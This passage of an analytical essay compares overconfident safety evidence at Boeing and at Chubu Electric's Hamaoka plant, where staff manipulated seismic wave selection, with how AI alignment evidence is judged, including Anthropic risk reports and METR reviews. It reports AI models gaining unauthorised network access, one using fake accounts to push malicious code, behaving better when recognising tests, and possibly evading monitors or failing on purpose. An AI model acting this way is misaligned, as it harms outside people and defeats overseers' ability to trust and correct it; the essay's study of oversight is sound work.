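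On 20 October the FAA certified the MAX 10, the largest model, after nearly 1,000 test flights. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act. Its approval started two deadlines for the rest of the fleet. Any 737 newly certificated from October 2027 must have a system to handle false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must update existing MAX aircraft by October 2029.

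These changes respond to the false stall warnings the crews faced in 2018 and 2019. The last aircraft will get the changes eleven years after the Lion Air crash. By December 2026, the full requirements of the Act had applied to only one approved design, and no MAX 10 had yet entered airline service, so there was no operating record to judge them by.

### How Chubu chose its earthquakes

The nuclear reforms had a much longer test at Hamaoka, a coastal plant about 200 km west of Tokyo, where seismologists expect a great earthquake from the Nankai Trough. Its owner, Chubu Electric, shut down the reactors in 2011 at the government's request, then applied to restart Unit 4 in February 2014 and Unit 3 in June 2015.

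Chubu first had to establish the standard ground motion, the strongest shaking that the plant must be built to withstand. This is part of the design basis, like the tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi. Chubu's summary from January 2024 gives a maximum acceleration of 1,200 gal (12 metres per second squared) for the area around Units 1 to 4, about 1.2 times the acceleration due to gravity.

One of Chubu's methods simulated a large earthquake by adding up the shaking from many small ones along the fault. Some details of a future earthquake can't be known, so the program filled some of them in with random numbers, and each run produced a different wave for the same earthquake. In January 2019 Chubu told the NRA that it produced 20 waves for each case, averaged them, and used the one closest to the average as the "representative wave". Engineers compared the waves by calculating how strongly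 each would shake structures that sway at different speeds.

Chubu's interim report to the government (March 2026) describes two practices that staff followed instead. From 2012 at the latest, they produced many sets of 20 waves, perhaps 100 sets, and chose the set they preferred. From 2018, they sometimes chose the wave before the rest of its set. They put the data for all the waves, around 2,000 in the report's example, into a spreadsheet and kept those that stayed within a limit already used for the plant's design. They picked one of these, then selected 19 others so that the chosen wave would be closest to their average.

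In some cases that combined two earthquakes, the staff allowed waves slightly above the limit, such as 1.1 times as strong. Before choosing a wave, they checked it with the engineers who designed the plant's equipment and buildings to resist earthquakes. The plant's design was therefore influencing the hazard estimate it should have been based on.

### A small example of the trick

Suppose ten simulations of one earthquake give peak accelerations of 700, 780, 820, 900, 960, 1,000, 1,060, 1,120, 1,260 and 1,400 gal, for an average of 1,000 gal. In this shortened example, the operator has to present five waves to the regulator instead of 20.

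| | Waves presented (gal) | Average | Wave closest to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five drawn at random | 700, 900, 1,000, 1,060, 1,400 | 1,012 | 1,000 |
| Four chosen to fit a preferred wave of 820 | 700, 780, 820, 900, 960 | 832 | 820 |

The manipulation reduces the required strength by 18%. A regulator who checks the second set will find that the average is correct and that 820 is the wave closest to it. The narrow spread might look suspicious, but staff with thousands of waves to choose from could build a set with a normal spread around almost any value.

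Producing many sets and choosing one has a smaller effect. If individual waves average 1,000 gal with a standard deviation of 200, the average of 20 waves has a standard deviation of 200/√20, or about 45 gal. The lowest of 100 such averages will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below 1,000, or near 890 gal. The waves in that set are a random sample, but the regulator does not know about the other 99 sets.

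The manipulation's effect on Hamaoka's results is unknown. When Chubu wrote its interim report, it had not established how much proper calculations would have changed them. The manipulation therefore shows that the NRA had no sound basis for believing the reactors would survive an earthquake, but not that they would have failed in one.

### Nine years of review

The NRA pressed Chubu to use more cautious earthquake assumptions. In 2016 it questioned Chubu's view that a geological structure near the plant was not an active fault, and Chubu agreed to treat it as one. In May 2018 the NRA told the company to include an earthquake on this fault, now called A-17, in its calculations. It also wanted Chubu to assume that earthquakes near the site could start at a depth shallower than 8 km, and Chubu changed the figure to 5 km.

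Chubu now had to recalculate the shaking with harsher assumptions. According to its interim report, staff began to choose the wave first at this point. The NRA's strictness had improved the assumptions but also given staff a stronger motive to manipulate the calculations.

The NRA examined the results in batches, and Chubu says the 225 representative waves last changed in April 2022. The standard ground motion was finalized at a review meeting on 29 September 2023, more than nine years after the first application. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRA considered it "generally appropriate". This acceptance covered one part of the application, and the NRA had not yet permitted either reactor to restart. Chubu hoped to complete the remaining reviews of the plant's equipment and geology by spring 2026.

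Chubu employees had objected much earlier. In August 2018, staff in the responsible department pointed out that the documents for the NRA did not explain how the company selected its waves. Others later questioned the practice itself and wanted the documents to describe what the department was actually doing, but the company changed nothing. *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that senior management dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021.

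Chubu's internal checks were also weak. The department had no detailed plan for calculating the ground motion, and it gave its contractor instructions in meetings and emails instead of a written specification. A small group reviewed the choice of waves without recording its reasons. Chubu did not apply its quality rules for design work because it regarded the ground motion as an input to the design.

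### How the manipulation came to light

A whistleblower contacted the NRA in February 2025, according to NDTV. The NRA approached Chubu in May. After a first meeting, staff told Chubu's president that they could answer the questions on technical grounds. Two more meetings followed, in July and September.

On 30 October the NRA asked for the contracts and the contractor's original reports. Less than four weeks later, the department told Chubu's compliance office that the reports showed the repeated sets and that it had no reasonable explanation for them. Chubu informed the NRA on 18 December and the public on 5 January 2026. Two days later the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called it "a fabrication of screening data" and said the review would stop (Jiji Press' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026)).

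NRA inspectors reported in July that the misconduct had continued after the regulator started asking questions (Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026)).

On 14 September 2026, an inquiry by outside lawyers reported improper practice in at least 208 of the 225 assessments, including false explanations and concealment (Xinhua, *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator*, 2026). The lawyers did not have enough material to decide on the other 17. Only some of the 208 cases involved choosing the wave first. Staff estimated in interviews that they had done this in 80 cases, while the contractor's reports showed repeated sets in at least 105.

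The inquiry found that top management had made an early restart a major business goal and had harshly reprimanded the team over the slow review, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). The inquiry did not link Chubu's president or chairman directly to the manipulation, but both men resigned. Chubu withdrew its applications and intends to reapply after reforming its organisation.

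On 26 November the company gave the industry minister an improvement plan and announced action against seven former executives (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026)). It asked the former chairman to return half of six months' pay. On 1 December, Xinhua, citing Japanese media, reported that the NRA's secretariat had put the breach in the most serious of four categories. The NRA was expected to decide on a penalty before the end of the year.

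### Which reforms can deal with false evidence

TEPCO's tsunami estimate and Boeing's hazard ranking were overconfident mainly because of what the analysts assumed or left out. A reviewer who read the documents could have challenged those choices. At Hamaoka, the NRA did challenge the assumptions it could see, but the documents falsely described how Chubu had done the calculation.

The method Chubu claimed to use might also have been overconfident. In *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, published by a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, Kamisawa (2026) considers it only a rough test of a plant's strength. A wave near the average is weaker than roughly half of those in the simulation. Chubu partly allowed for this by calculating additional cases with harsher assumptions about the earthquake. Experts could openly debate whether that allowance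 was large enough if the calculations were honest.

Some of the staff may not have thought of their work as fraud. According to the broadcaster CBC, the inquiry found that they had their own theory to justify it. Every wave came from a simulation of the right earthquake, so they could easily have argued that any one of the waves was a possible outcome. But this does not excuse telling the NRA that they had used a different procedure.

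| Reform | What it does about honest overconfidence | What it does about falsified evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent nuclear regulator | Makes reviewers freer to challenge assumptions | Helps once there is a reason for suspicion |
| Power over licensed plants | Allows the regulator to replace outdated values | Allows it to act after discovering the fraud |
| Risk assessment of earthquakes and tsunamis | Includes hazards that analysts used to omit | Nothing, since false inputs give a false result |
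| FAA review of assumptions about pilots | Tests whether the expected response is realistic | Helps only if officials see the original test results |
| Duty to disclose critical aircraft systems | Gives reviewers more to examine | Forbids concealment, but relies on the manufacturer to comply |

Most of the reforms address honest mistakes. Hamaoka suggests that the nuclear reforms help with these, since the NRA made Chubu accept a nearby fault and a shallower earthquake. These reforms were less effective against falsification. If the whistleblower had stayed silent, the NRA would probably have kept relying on the manipulated ground motion when deciding whether to let the reactors restart.

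Kamisawa thinks the NRA should at least have checked the supporting data and how Chubu produced them. The NRA could argue that there was too much material to check. When Chubu later searched the Unit 4 application for similar problems, its staff went through about 44,000 pages of review documents and 78,000 pages of supporting evidence.

But the NRA could have checked a sample instead of reading everything. The contractor's reports showed one of the two practices in at least 108 of the 225 cases. If inspectors had picked five cases at random and compared the original reports with Chubu's explanation, they would have had a 96% chance of picking at least one of those 108. This assumes that the reports would have shown as much during the review, and a company that expects such checks might keep fewer records.

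Independent calculation does not depend on the company's records. In the example with a true average of 1,000 gal and a standard deviation of 200, the NRA could run its own set of 20 waves and expect an average within about 90 gal of the true one. An operator's claim of 820 would be about four standard errors below the true average. The NRA could also choose the random numbers itself and require the operator to use them, so that the staff could not run the program repeatedly and keep the result they liked.

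## What the record implies for accepting evidence of AI alignment

Chubu Electric needed the NRA's permission to restart Hamaoka, and the NRA could demand the contractor's original reports. AI developers generally don't need permission to train or release a model, and they largely decide for themselves whether their evidence of safety is good enough.

Much of that evidence concerns what a model can do. Alignment evidence is evidence that an AI system will not pursue harmful aims of its own, whatever its abilities.

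### Who accepts the evidence today

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, publishes long risk reports that resemble safety cases. Its staff wrote the first in 2025 as practice for obligations the company might later take on under its own safety policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated that there was a very low, though not fully negligible, risk that a model's misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

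METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed these reports from the start. It also ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how the company monitored them. METR can publish its disagreement with a company but cannot stop the company from using a model.

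The law requires some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the accompanying code of practice also send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report for each of these models.

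The European Commission can demand information, impose fines and order a model off the market. But neither the EU's law nor California's, as enacted, makes a developer wait for an official to approve its safety argument. So no regulator in either place accepts alignment evidence the way the FAA accepts an aircraft's safety assessment.

A company can also change its own policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A nuclear operator that wanted the same flexibility would have to persuade a regulator first.

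### Why developers will need alignment evidence

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This inability argument doesn't require knowing anything about the model's aims. The developer supports it by giving the model dangerous tasks and recording that it fails them.

TEPCO's tsunami estimate was wrong from the beginning, but an inability argument can be right when a developer makes it and wrong a few months later, because the next model succeeds at tasks the earlier one failed.

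The tests are also becoming less useful. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Its models had reached the top of the available tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

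By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research had also become harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

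Once a model is capable enough to do serious harm, its developer has to argue that it won't. The methods for showing this are immature. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has improved a model's aims or only taught it to do well on the tests.

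Even Anthropic's current argument about alignment depends on its models being unable to hide misbehaviour. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without leaving evidence. It then claims that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to exist unnoticed. The absence of such behaviour in tests and logs supports this second claim only if the models could not have hidden it. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the models did have strong covert capabilities. A more capable model could therefore weaken both the inability argument and the evidence from tests and logs meant to replace it.

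### What METR agreed with

Anthropic's August report covered Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a somewhat stronger model that the company keeps for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its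 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR called its review "relatively lightweight". It worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could judge the report's reasoning but could not check it against the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR says the process changed none of METR's conclusions.

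A reader who remembers only that METR agreed with Anthropic could draw the wrong lesson for the next model. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned times the chance that such a model would cause a catastrophe within a year. With invented numbers, two quite different arguments can both give a risk below one in ten thousand.

| Why the current model's risk is low | Current model (1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding) | Stronger successor (1 in 10 chance of succeeding) |
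|---|---|---|
| Limited capability only (5% chance of misalignment) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| Limited capability and strong alignment evidence (0.05% chance) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

Both rows pass for the current model, but only the second passes for its successor. METR's reasons put Anthropic closer to the first row.

If a company or regulator records a model's risk only as "low", a developer can cite that finding as a precedent in its next safety argument. The developer might point out that it trained the new model in much the same way as the last one, which outside reviewers had judged low-risk. It would then be assuming that the training produces an aligned model, which nobody had shown. The FDA approved a chain of hip implants in a similar way, accepting earlier approvals in place of evidence that had never been supplied. Reviewers can make this harder by including the reason in the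 finding, for example that the risk is low only while the model cannot evade monitoring.

### Where the earlier faults could recur

#### Omitted hazards

TEPCO left tsunamis out of its risk assessment. Anthropic works from a list of eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, such as an AI sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, or copying itself to outside computers. It claims that this threat modelling is sufficient.

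Mowshowitz objects that success against all eight threats is weak evidence about a ninth if the same company writes the list and designs its defences around it. The evidence would be stronger if the designers hadn't seen the list beforehand. He also criticises the list for concentrating on deliberate harm, since a capable system could do great damage incidentally while pursuing another goal.

Real incidents give this objection some support. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An analyst who asked only whether Claude intended harm could easily have missed the danger of an agent that wrongly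 believed it was in a simulation.

The comparison with Fukushima is imperfect because TEPCO had a named hazard, geological evidence and a rough frequency. Nobody has a historical record of AI catastrophes for estimating how often the threats on Anthropic's list might occur, let alone those missing from it. But AI developers see near misses much more often than seismologists see great earthquakes, so they have more chances to correct the list.

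#### A clean record

The civil engineers' method took the largest recorded earthquake in each zone as the largest possible one. Anthropic similarly uses its experience with earlier models as one reason to think that Mythos 5 and Model 2 have no severe hidden misalignment.

METR (2026) also relied on a clean record when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

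A record of use with no known sabotage is evidence of alignment, but its strength depends on how many opportunities for serious harm the model had. Suppose the model completed a billion tasks, and one in ten million offered a realistic chance of serious sabotage. The record then contains only 100 relevant cases. By the rule of three, 100 cases without sabotage are consistent with a sabotage rate of up to 3% in such cases, assuming that somebody would have noticed any sabotage.

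Japanese engineers had too short a record of the Japan Trench, but the trench had stayed much the same for centuries. AI developers may have a very long record of testing that doesn't apply to a new model, because the model differs from its predecessors. Anthropic warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. But developers can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times, while seismologists can't repeat an earthquake.

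#### Assumed oversight

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and stop unwanted MCAS movements within seconds, and Anthropic similarly assumes that its monitoring would probably catch a model misbehaving inside the company. It argues that a model would need several attempts to cause a catastrophe, that monitors would cover many of them, and that staff would notice at least one and respond in time.

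A misaligned model's attempts to evade monitoring may look independent when a single factor can affect them all, as happened with the backup generators at Fukushima. If monitors cover 30% of attempts and detect half of those they cover, each attempt has a 15% chance of detection. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. But a model that acts only where it isn't monitored would never be caught. If there is a one-in-five chance that a misaligned model could do this reliably, the overall chance of detection falls to about 77%.

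Safeguards can also be missing when people think they are working. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Because these filters guard against misuse by people, the lapse is little evidence about the models' aims, but it shows that a safety argument cannot assume a safeguard is in use just because it exists. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two AI researchers interviewed by Gioino (2026) in *'We can't trust them completely'*, complain more broadly that companies have often not deployed safeguards on internal models.

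Detection was slow in the security tests as well. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and Mowshowitz notes that it did so only after events at OpenAI. The search missed some transcripts with internet access, and a fourth incident turned up in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

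Relying on monitors to catch a misaligned model differs in two ways from relying on pilots to counter MCAS. A misaligned model might exploit gaps in monitoring, whereas MCAS did not choose moments when the crew was distracted. Monitoring is also much easier to test than a pilot's reactions, because a developer can plant thousands of staged attacks among ordinary work and count how many the monitors catch. Boeing's simulator tests left out the other alarms, so an AI developer should plant its attacks among realistic workloads and false alarms, without warning the staff who respond.

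#### Self-written reports

The FAA lets Boeing's staff make some findings on its behalf, but it can take that authority back, as it did in 2019 with the airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. An AI company writes its own safety argument, decides whether it is good enough, and chooses who may look at the evidence. No regulator delegated the decision to accept the argument, because none had it to begin with.

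In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). This addresses one weakness of the Hamaoka review, in which the regulator had for years seen only Chubu's account of its calculations.

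An assessor's access to evidence does not guarantee that the public can check the result. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement of the redacted evidence.

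Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and strong social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because a company could still ignore METR's findings even if more staff and stricter conflict-of-interest rules improved them. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's methods, which is some evidence that it does not simply approve whatever it receives.

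### When a model recognises the test

An AI model may behave better when the situation looks like a test, a possibility that researchers call evaluation awareness. Physical hazards such as tsunamis do not respond to measurement in this way. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in March was that evaluation awareness could have weakened the alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had not caught.

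One case shows how hard the resulting evidence is to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

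Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether the models improved because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. If a newer model took no such action in 43 runs, the rule of three would put its true rate below about 7%, compared with the 21% observed for Mythos 5. That limit would apply outside the laboratory only if the model behaved the same way there.

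Bayes' theorem shows how much it matters whether a misaligned model can recognise a test. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. An aligned model passes the test 99% of the time. A misaligned model passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and 99% of the time if it does. A pass therefore lowers the reviewer's estimate to about 2% if a misaligned model wouldn't recognise the test, but leaves it at 10% if it would.

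| Share of misaligned models that recognise tests | Suspicion after one pass | Suspicion after very many passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | Close to 0% |
| Half | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, no number of further tests of the same kind can bring the suspicion of misalignment below 5.3%. The tests rule out misaligned models that fail them but cannot detect those that pass. To reduce the suspicion further, a developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a way of reading the model's internal workings that does not depend on its behaviour. Repeating the tests is like doing two tsunami studies from the same historical catalogue, except that here misalignment, the property being tested for, may itself make the evidence misleading.

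Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, but argues that this only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz replies that awareness undermines them more if the model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters. The table supports him, since the aligned models' awareness has no effect on the result.

### Arguments with their doubts written in

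Bloomfield and Rushby want people who write safety cases to look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if they were true. For example, somebody can try to confirm or rule out the defeater "The model passed because it recognised the test", whereas "The analysis may be incomplete" is too vague to investigate.

A developer can honestly respond to a defeater, or reason to doubt a safety claim, by refuting it with evidence, narrowing the claim until the doubt no longer affects it, or leaving it unresolved and explaining why the remaining risk is tolerable. If the doubt is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, the developer might disguise tests as ordinary work and compare the results with real use. If the results still differ, the developer should withdraw the claim that the model behaves well in general and claim only that it has behaved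 well under test.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that distinguishes a claim from its opposite. Passing an alignment test, even with a high score, is weak evidence of alignment if a deceptive model would pass as often as an aligned one. The Nimrod's thirty years of flight would have looked less reassuring by the same standard.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that most work on AI safety cases starts too late. Researchers at AISI and elsewhere generally take a finished model and argue that it is safe to deploy because tests have not revealed a serious problem. In aerospace, tests are one part of an argument that starts with design decisions and continues until the aircraft is retired. An equivalent argument for AI would cover choices about training data, the risks of a new architecture, and what the company does after release.

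They also find gaps in the reasoning of published examples. One template for a cybersecurity argument puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is enough. Test results alone cannot support that claim, because someone still has to explain why a system that fails at the test tasks would also fail at the attacks that matter.

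Feakins and colleagues worry about "paper safety", in which people produce documents to confirm a decision already made. Haddon-Cave made the same complaint about the Nimrod. Industry authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, reviewed and rejected the "risk cases" he proposed. Feakins and colleagues would keep the safety case and tie it to continuous risk management.

A 2025 proposal by Hilton and colleagues at AISI includes separate safety cases for different stages, such as the first phase of training. Feakins and colleagues object that this splits up decisions that affect one another. A practical argument for the split is that a developer has to decide whether to start training long before it has a finished model to examine. Linked cases would meet both concerns if a doubt left open at one stage automatically became a defeater at the next.

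Cotra, whose own work includes investigations with METR, has the more basic reservation that company claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify. She thinks reviewers should first help produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can check the evaluators' judgement as well as the company's. This suggests that a future regulator would need to see measurements and incidents before it could sensibly set a pass mark.

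### One way to accept an argument conditionally

Suppose a company wants to use a new model as a software agent on its internal systems, and a regulator can refuse permission. The company cannot show that the model is aligned, but it has fairly good evidence that the model cannot evade its monitors. The regulator could accept this narrower claim for 90 days, for one version of the model and one set of permissions.

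| Assumption | Evidence at the start | Event that ends the acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot evade the monitors | It fails in all 300 staged attempts | One successful evasion, in testing or in use |
| Monitors cover every agent with sensitive access | The log of running agents matches the monitoring log | An agent runs unmonitored for more than 24 hours |
| Staff stop a dangerous agent within an hour | They succeed in every unannounced drill | A missed drill or a late response |
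| Test systems have no outside connection | An independent tester cannot reach the internet from them | Any unplanned connection |
| The model and its permissions stay the same | The company registers both with the regulator | Further training, new tools or wider access |

If the model tried to evade the monitors 300 times and failed every time, that would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that it evades them less than 1% of the time. The claim would be undermined if the model had failed on purpose, so testers should also train a copy of the model specifically to evade the monitors and see whether it can learn to do so.

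The expiry date should reflect how fast the danger is growing. Suppose the chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe rises tenfold in a year as the company gives its models better tools and learns to use them more effectively. If the regulator has allowed for a doubling, its margin will last log₁₀ 2 of a year, or about three and a half months. A 90-day acceptance would expire within that time, but by the end of a one-year acceptance the chance would be five times what the regulator had allowed for.

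After the 90 days, permission would lapse unless the company made a new case showing that its old assumptions still held. At Fukushima, the burden of proof was instead on those who doubted the assumed tsunami height. The regulator would also record that it had accepted an argument based on the system's limited ability, so that nobody could later cite the decision as evidence of alignment.

There are partial precedents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's 2025 argument that its pilot assessment would also cover future models within a stated scope. Such a scope limits which models an old conclusion can cover, but it does not make the conclusion expire. In a June progress report, METR (2026) judged that, for misalignment, periodic assessments of a whole company looked much more promising than assessments of a single model at its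 public release. Public release is a poor trigger for review because a company may use a stronger model internally and never release it.

Strict conditions can interrupt safe work. If each of the five assumptions had a 5% chance of a false alarm in 90 days, the chance of at least one needless interruption would be 23%. The company would then press for looser conditions or hesitate to report minor failures. The regulator could reduce this pressure by letting the company return to an older, already accepted model during the investigation. It should also penalise a concealed failure much more heavily than a reported one.

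Renewal can also become a formality, especially if the company has built its business around the model. To prevent this, the regulator would have to refuse some renewals and keep enough independent expertise to know which ones, but none of the conditions in the table would make it willing to refuse.

### Is safety engineering the wrong model?

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that safety cases from aviation and nuclear power are a poor analogy for AI. Engineers in those fields mostly manage complicated systems made of parts they can understand and test. An AI system may have a simple overall structure built around a component that nobody understands well. The risks that concern him are also adversarial, because a model or a person may look for a way around the safeguards.

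A reactor analyst can multiply the probabilities of separate failures because a pump's failure isn't timed to coincide with a generator's. An intelligent opponent, however, can wait until all the safeguards fail together. So even if tests show that three safeguards each fail one time in ten, they don't justify claiming that all three will fail together only one time in a thousand. Guarding against such an opponent is more like protecting a company against a disloyal employee, and methods for building safety cases against such threats are still experimental.

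The objection is weaker against the broader practice of writing down a claim, its assumptions and the evidence for each. A developer can assume that the model is hostile and argue that the developer's safeguards would still contain it. AISI researchers have sketched a safety case of this kind, which they call a control case. Testers must then look for the worst moment instead of averaging over ordinary ones, although the model can still choose when to act.

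Safety engineers have also dealt with people who worked around a review, as Chubu's staff did at Hamaoka. Reviewers of AI need the same checks on a company's evidence, such as comparing original records and repeating calculations. They also need methods for cases where the model itself may be shaping the evidence. Older industries offer little guidance on this because their machines did not work around reviews.

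Some defenders of safety cases draw a different conclusion from the analogy's failure. They say that if nobody can make a convincing argument that a powerful AI system is safe, the regulator has learned something important about the system. An airline could not justify flying an aircraft it couldn't explain by saying that the parts were unusually hard to understand. This reply assumes that somebody can refuse permission and that competitors elsewhere would not go ahead anyway.

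If the law requires only a safety case that satisfies the regulator, officials under political pressure can approve a weak one. A fixed rule, such as a requirement to monitor every internal agent, is easier to enforce and harder to reinterpret, but it can become obsolete, as Japan's fixed tsunami height did. A regulator could impose a few fixed duties, including disclosure of incidents, and still require an argument about the risks those duties don't cover.

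Another criticism is that writing safety cases damages judgement. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, says that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Someone who has to defend a conclusion will look for evidence that supports it, as the team behind the Nimrod safety case did. Feakins and colleagues answer that a properly made safety case helps developers collect evidence about risk throughout development. Both views could be right if one team gathers the evidence and another gets credit for finding flaws in the argument.

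Rejecting every imperfect argument would not necessarily stop anyone from using AI. Companies would still make decisions, perhaps under commercial or military pressure, and outsiders might never learn their reasons. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but changed his mind because they contained alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose. The public learned from one report that the biological weapons filters had been off, and METR could question the case for alignment because Anthropic had set it out claim by claim.

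That is a good reason to publish weak arguments, but not to call them adequate. A reviewer can find the case for alignment unsupported and still advise that a limited use is tolerable because the model is weak. If a government or company decides to go further for another reason, such as a rival's progress, it can record that reason separately and take responsibility for the decision.
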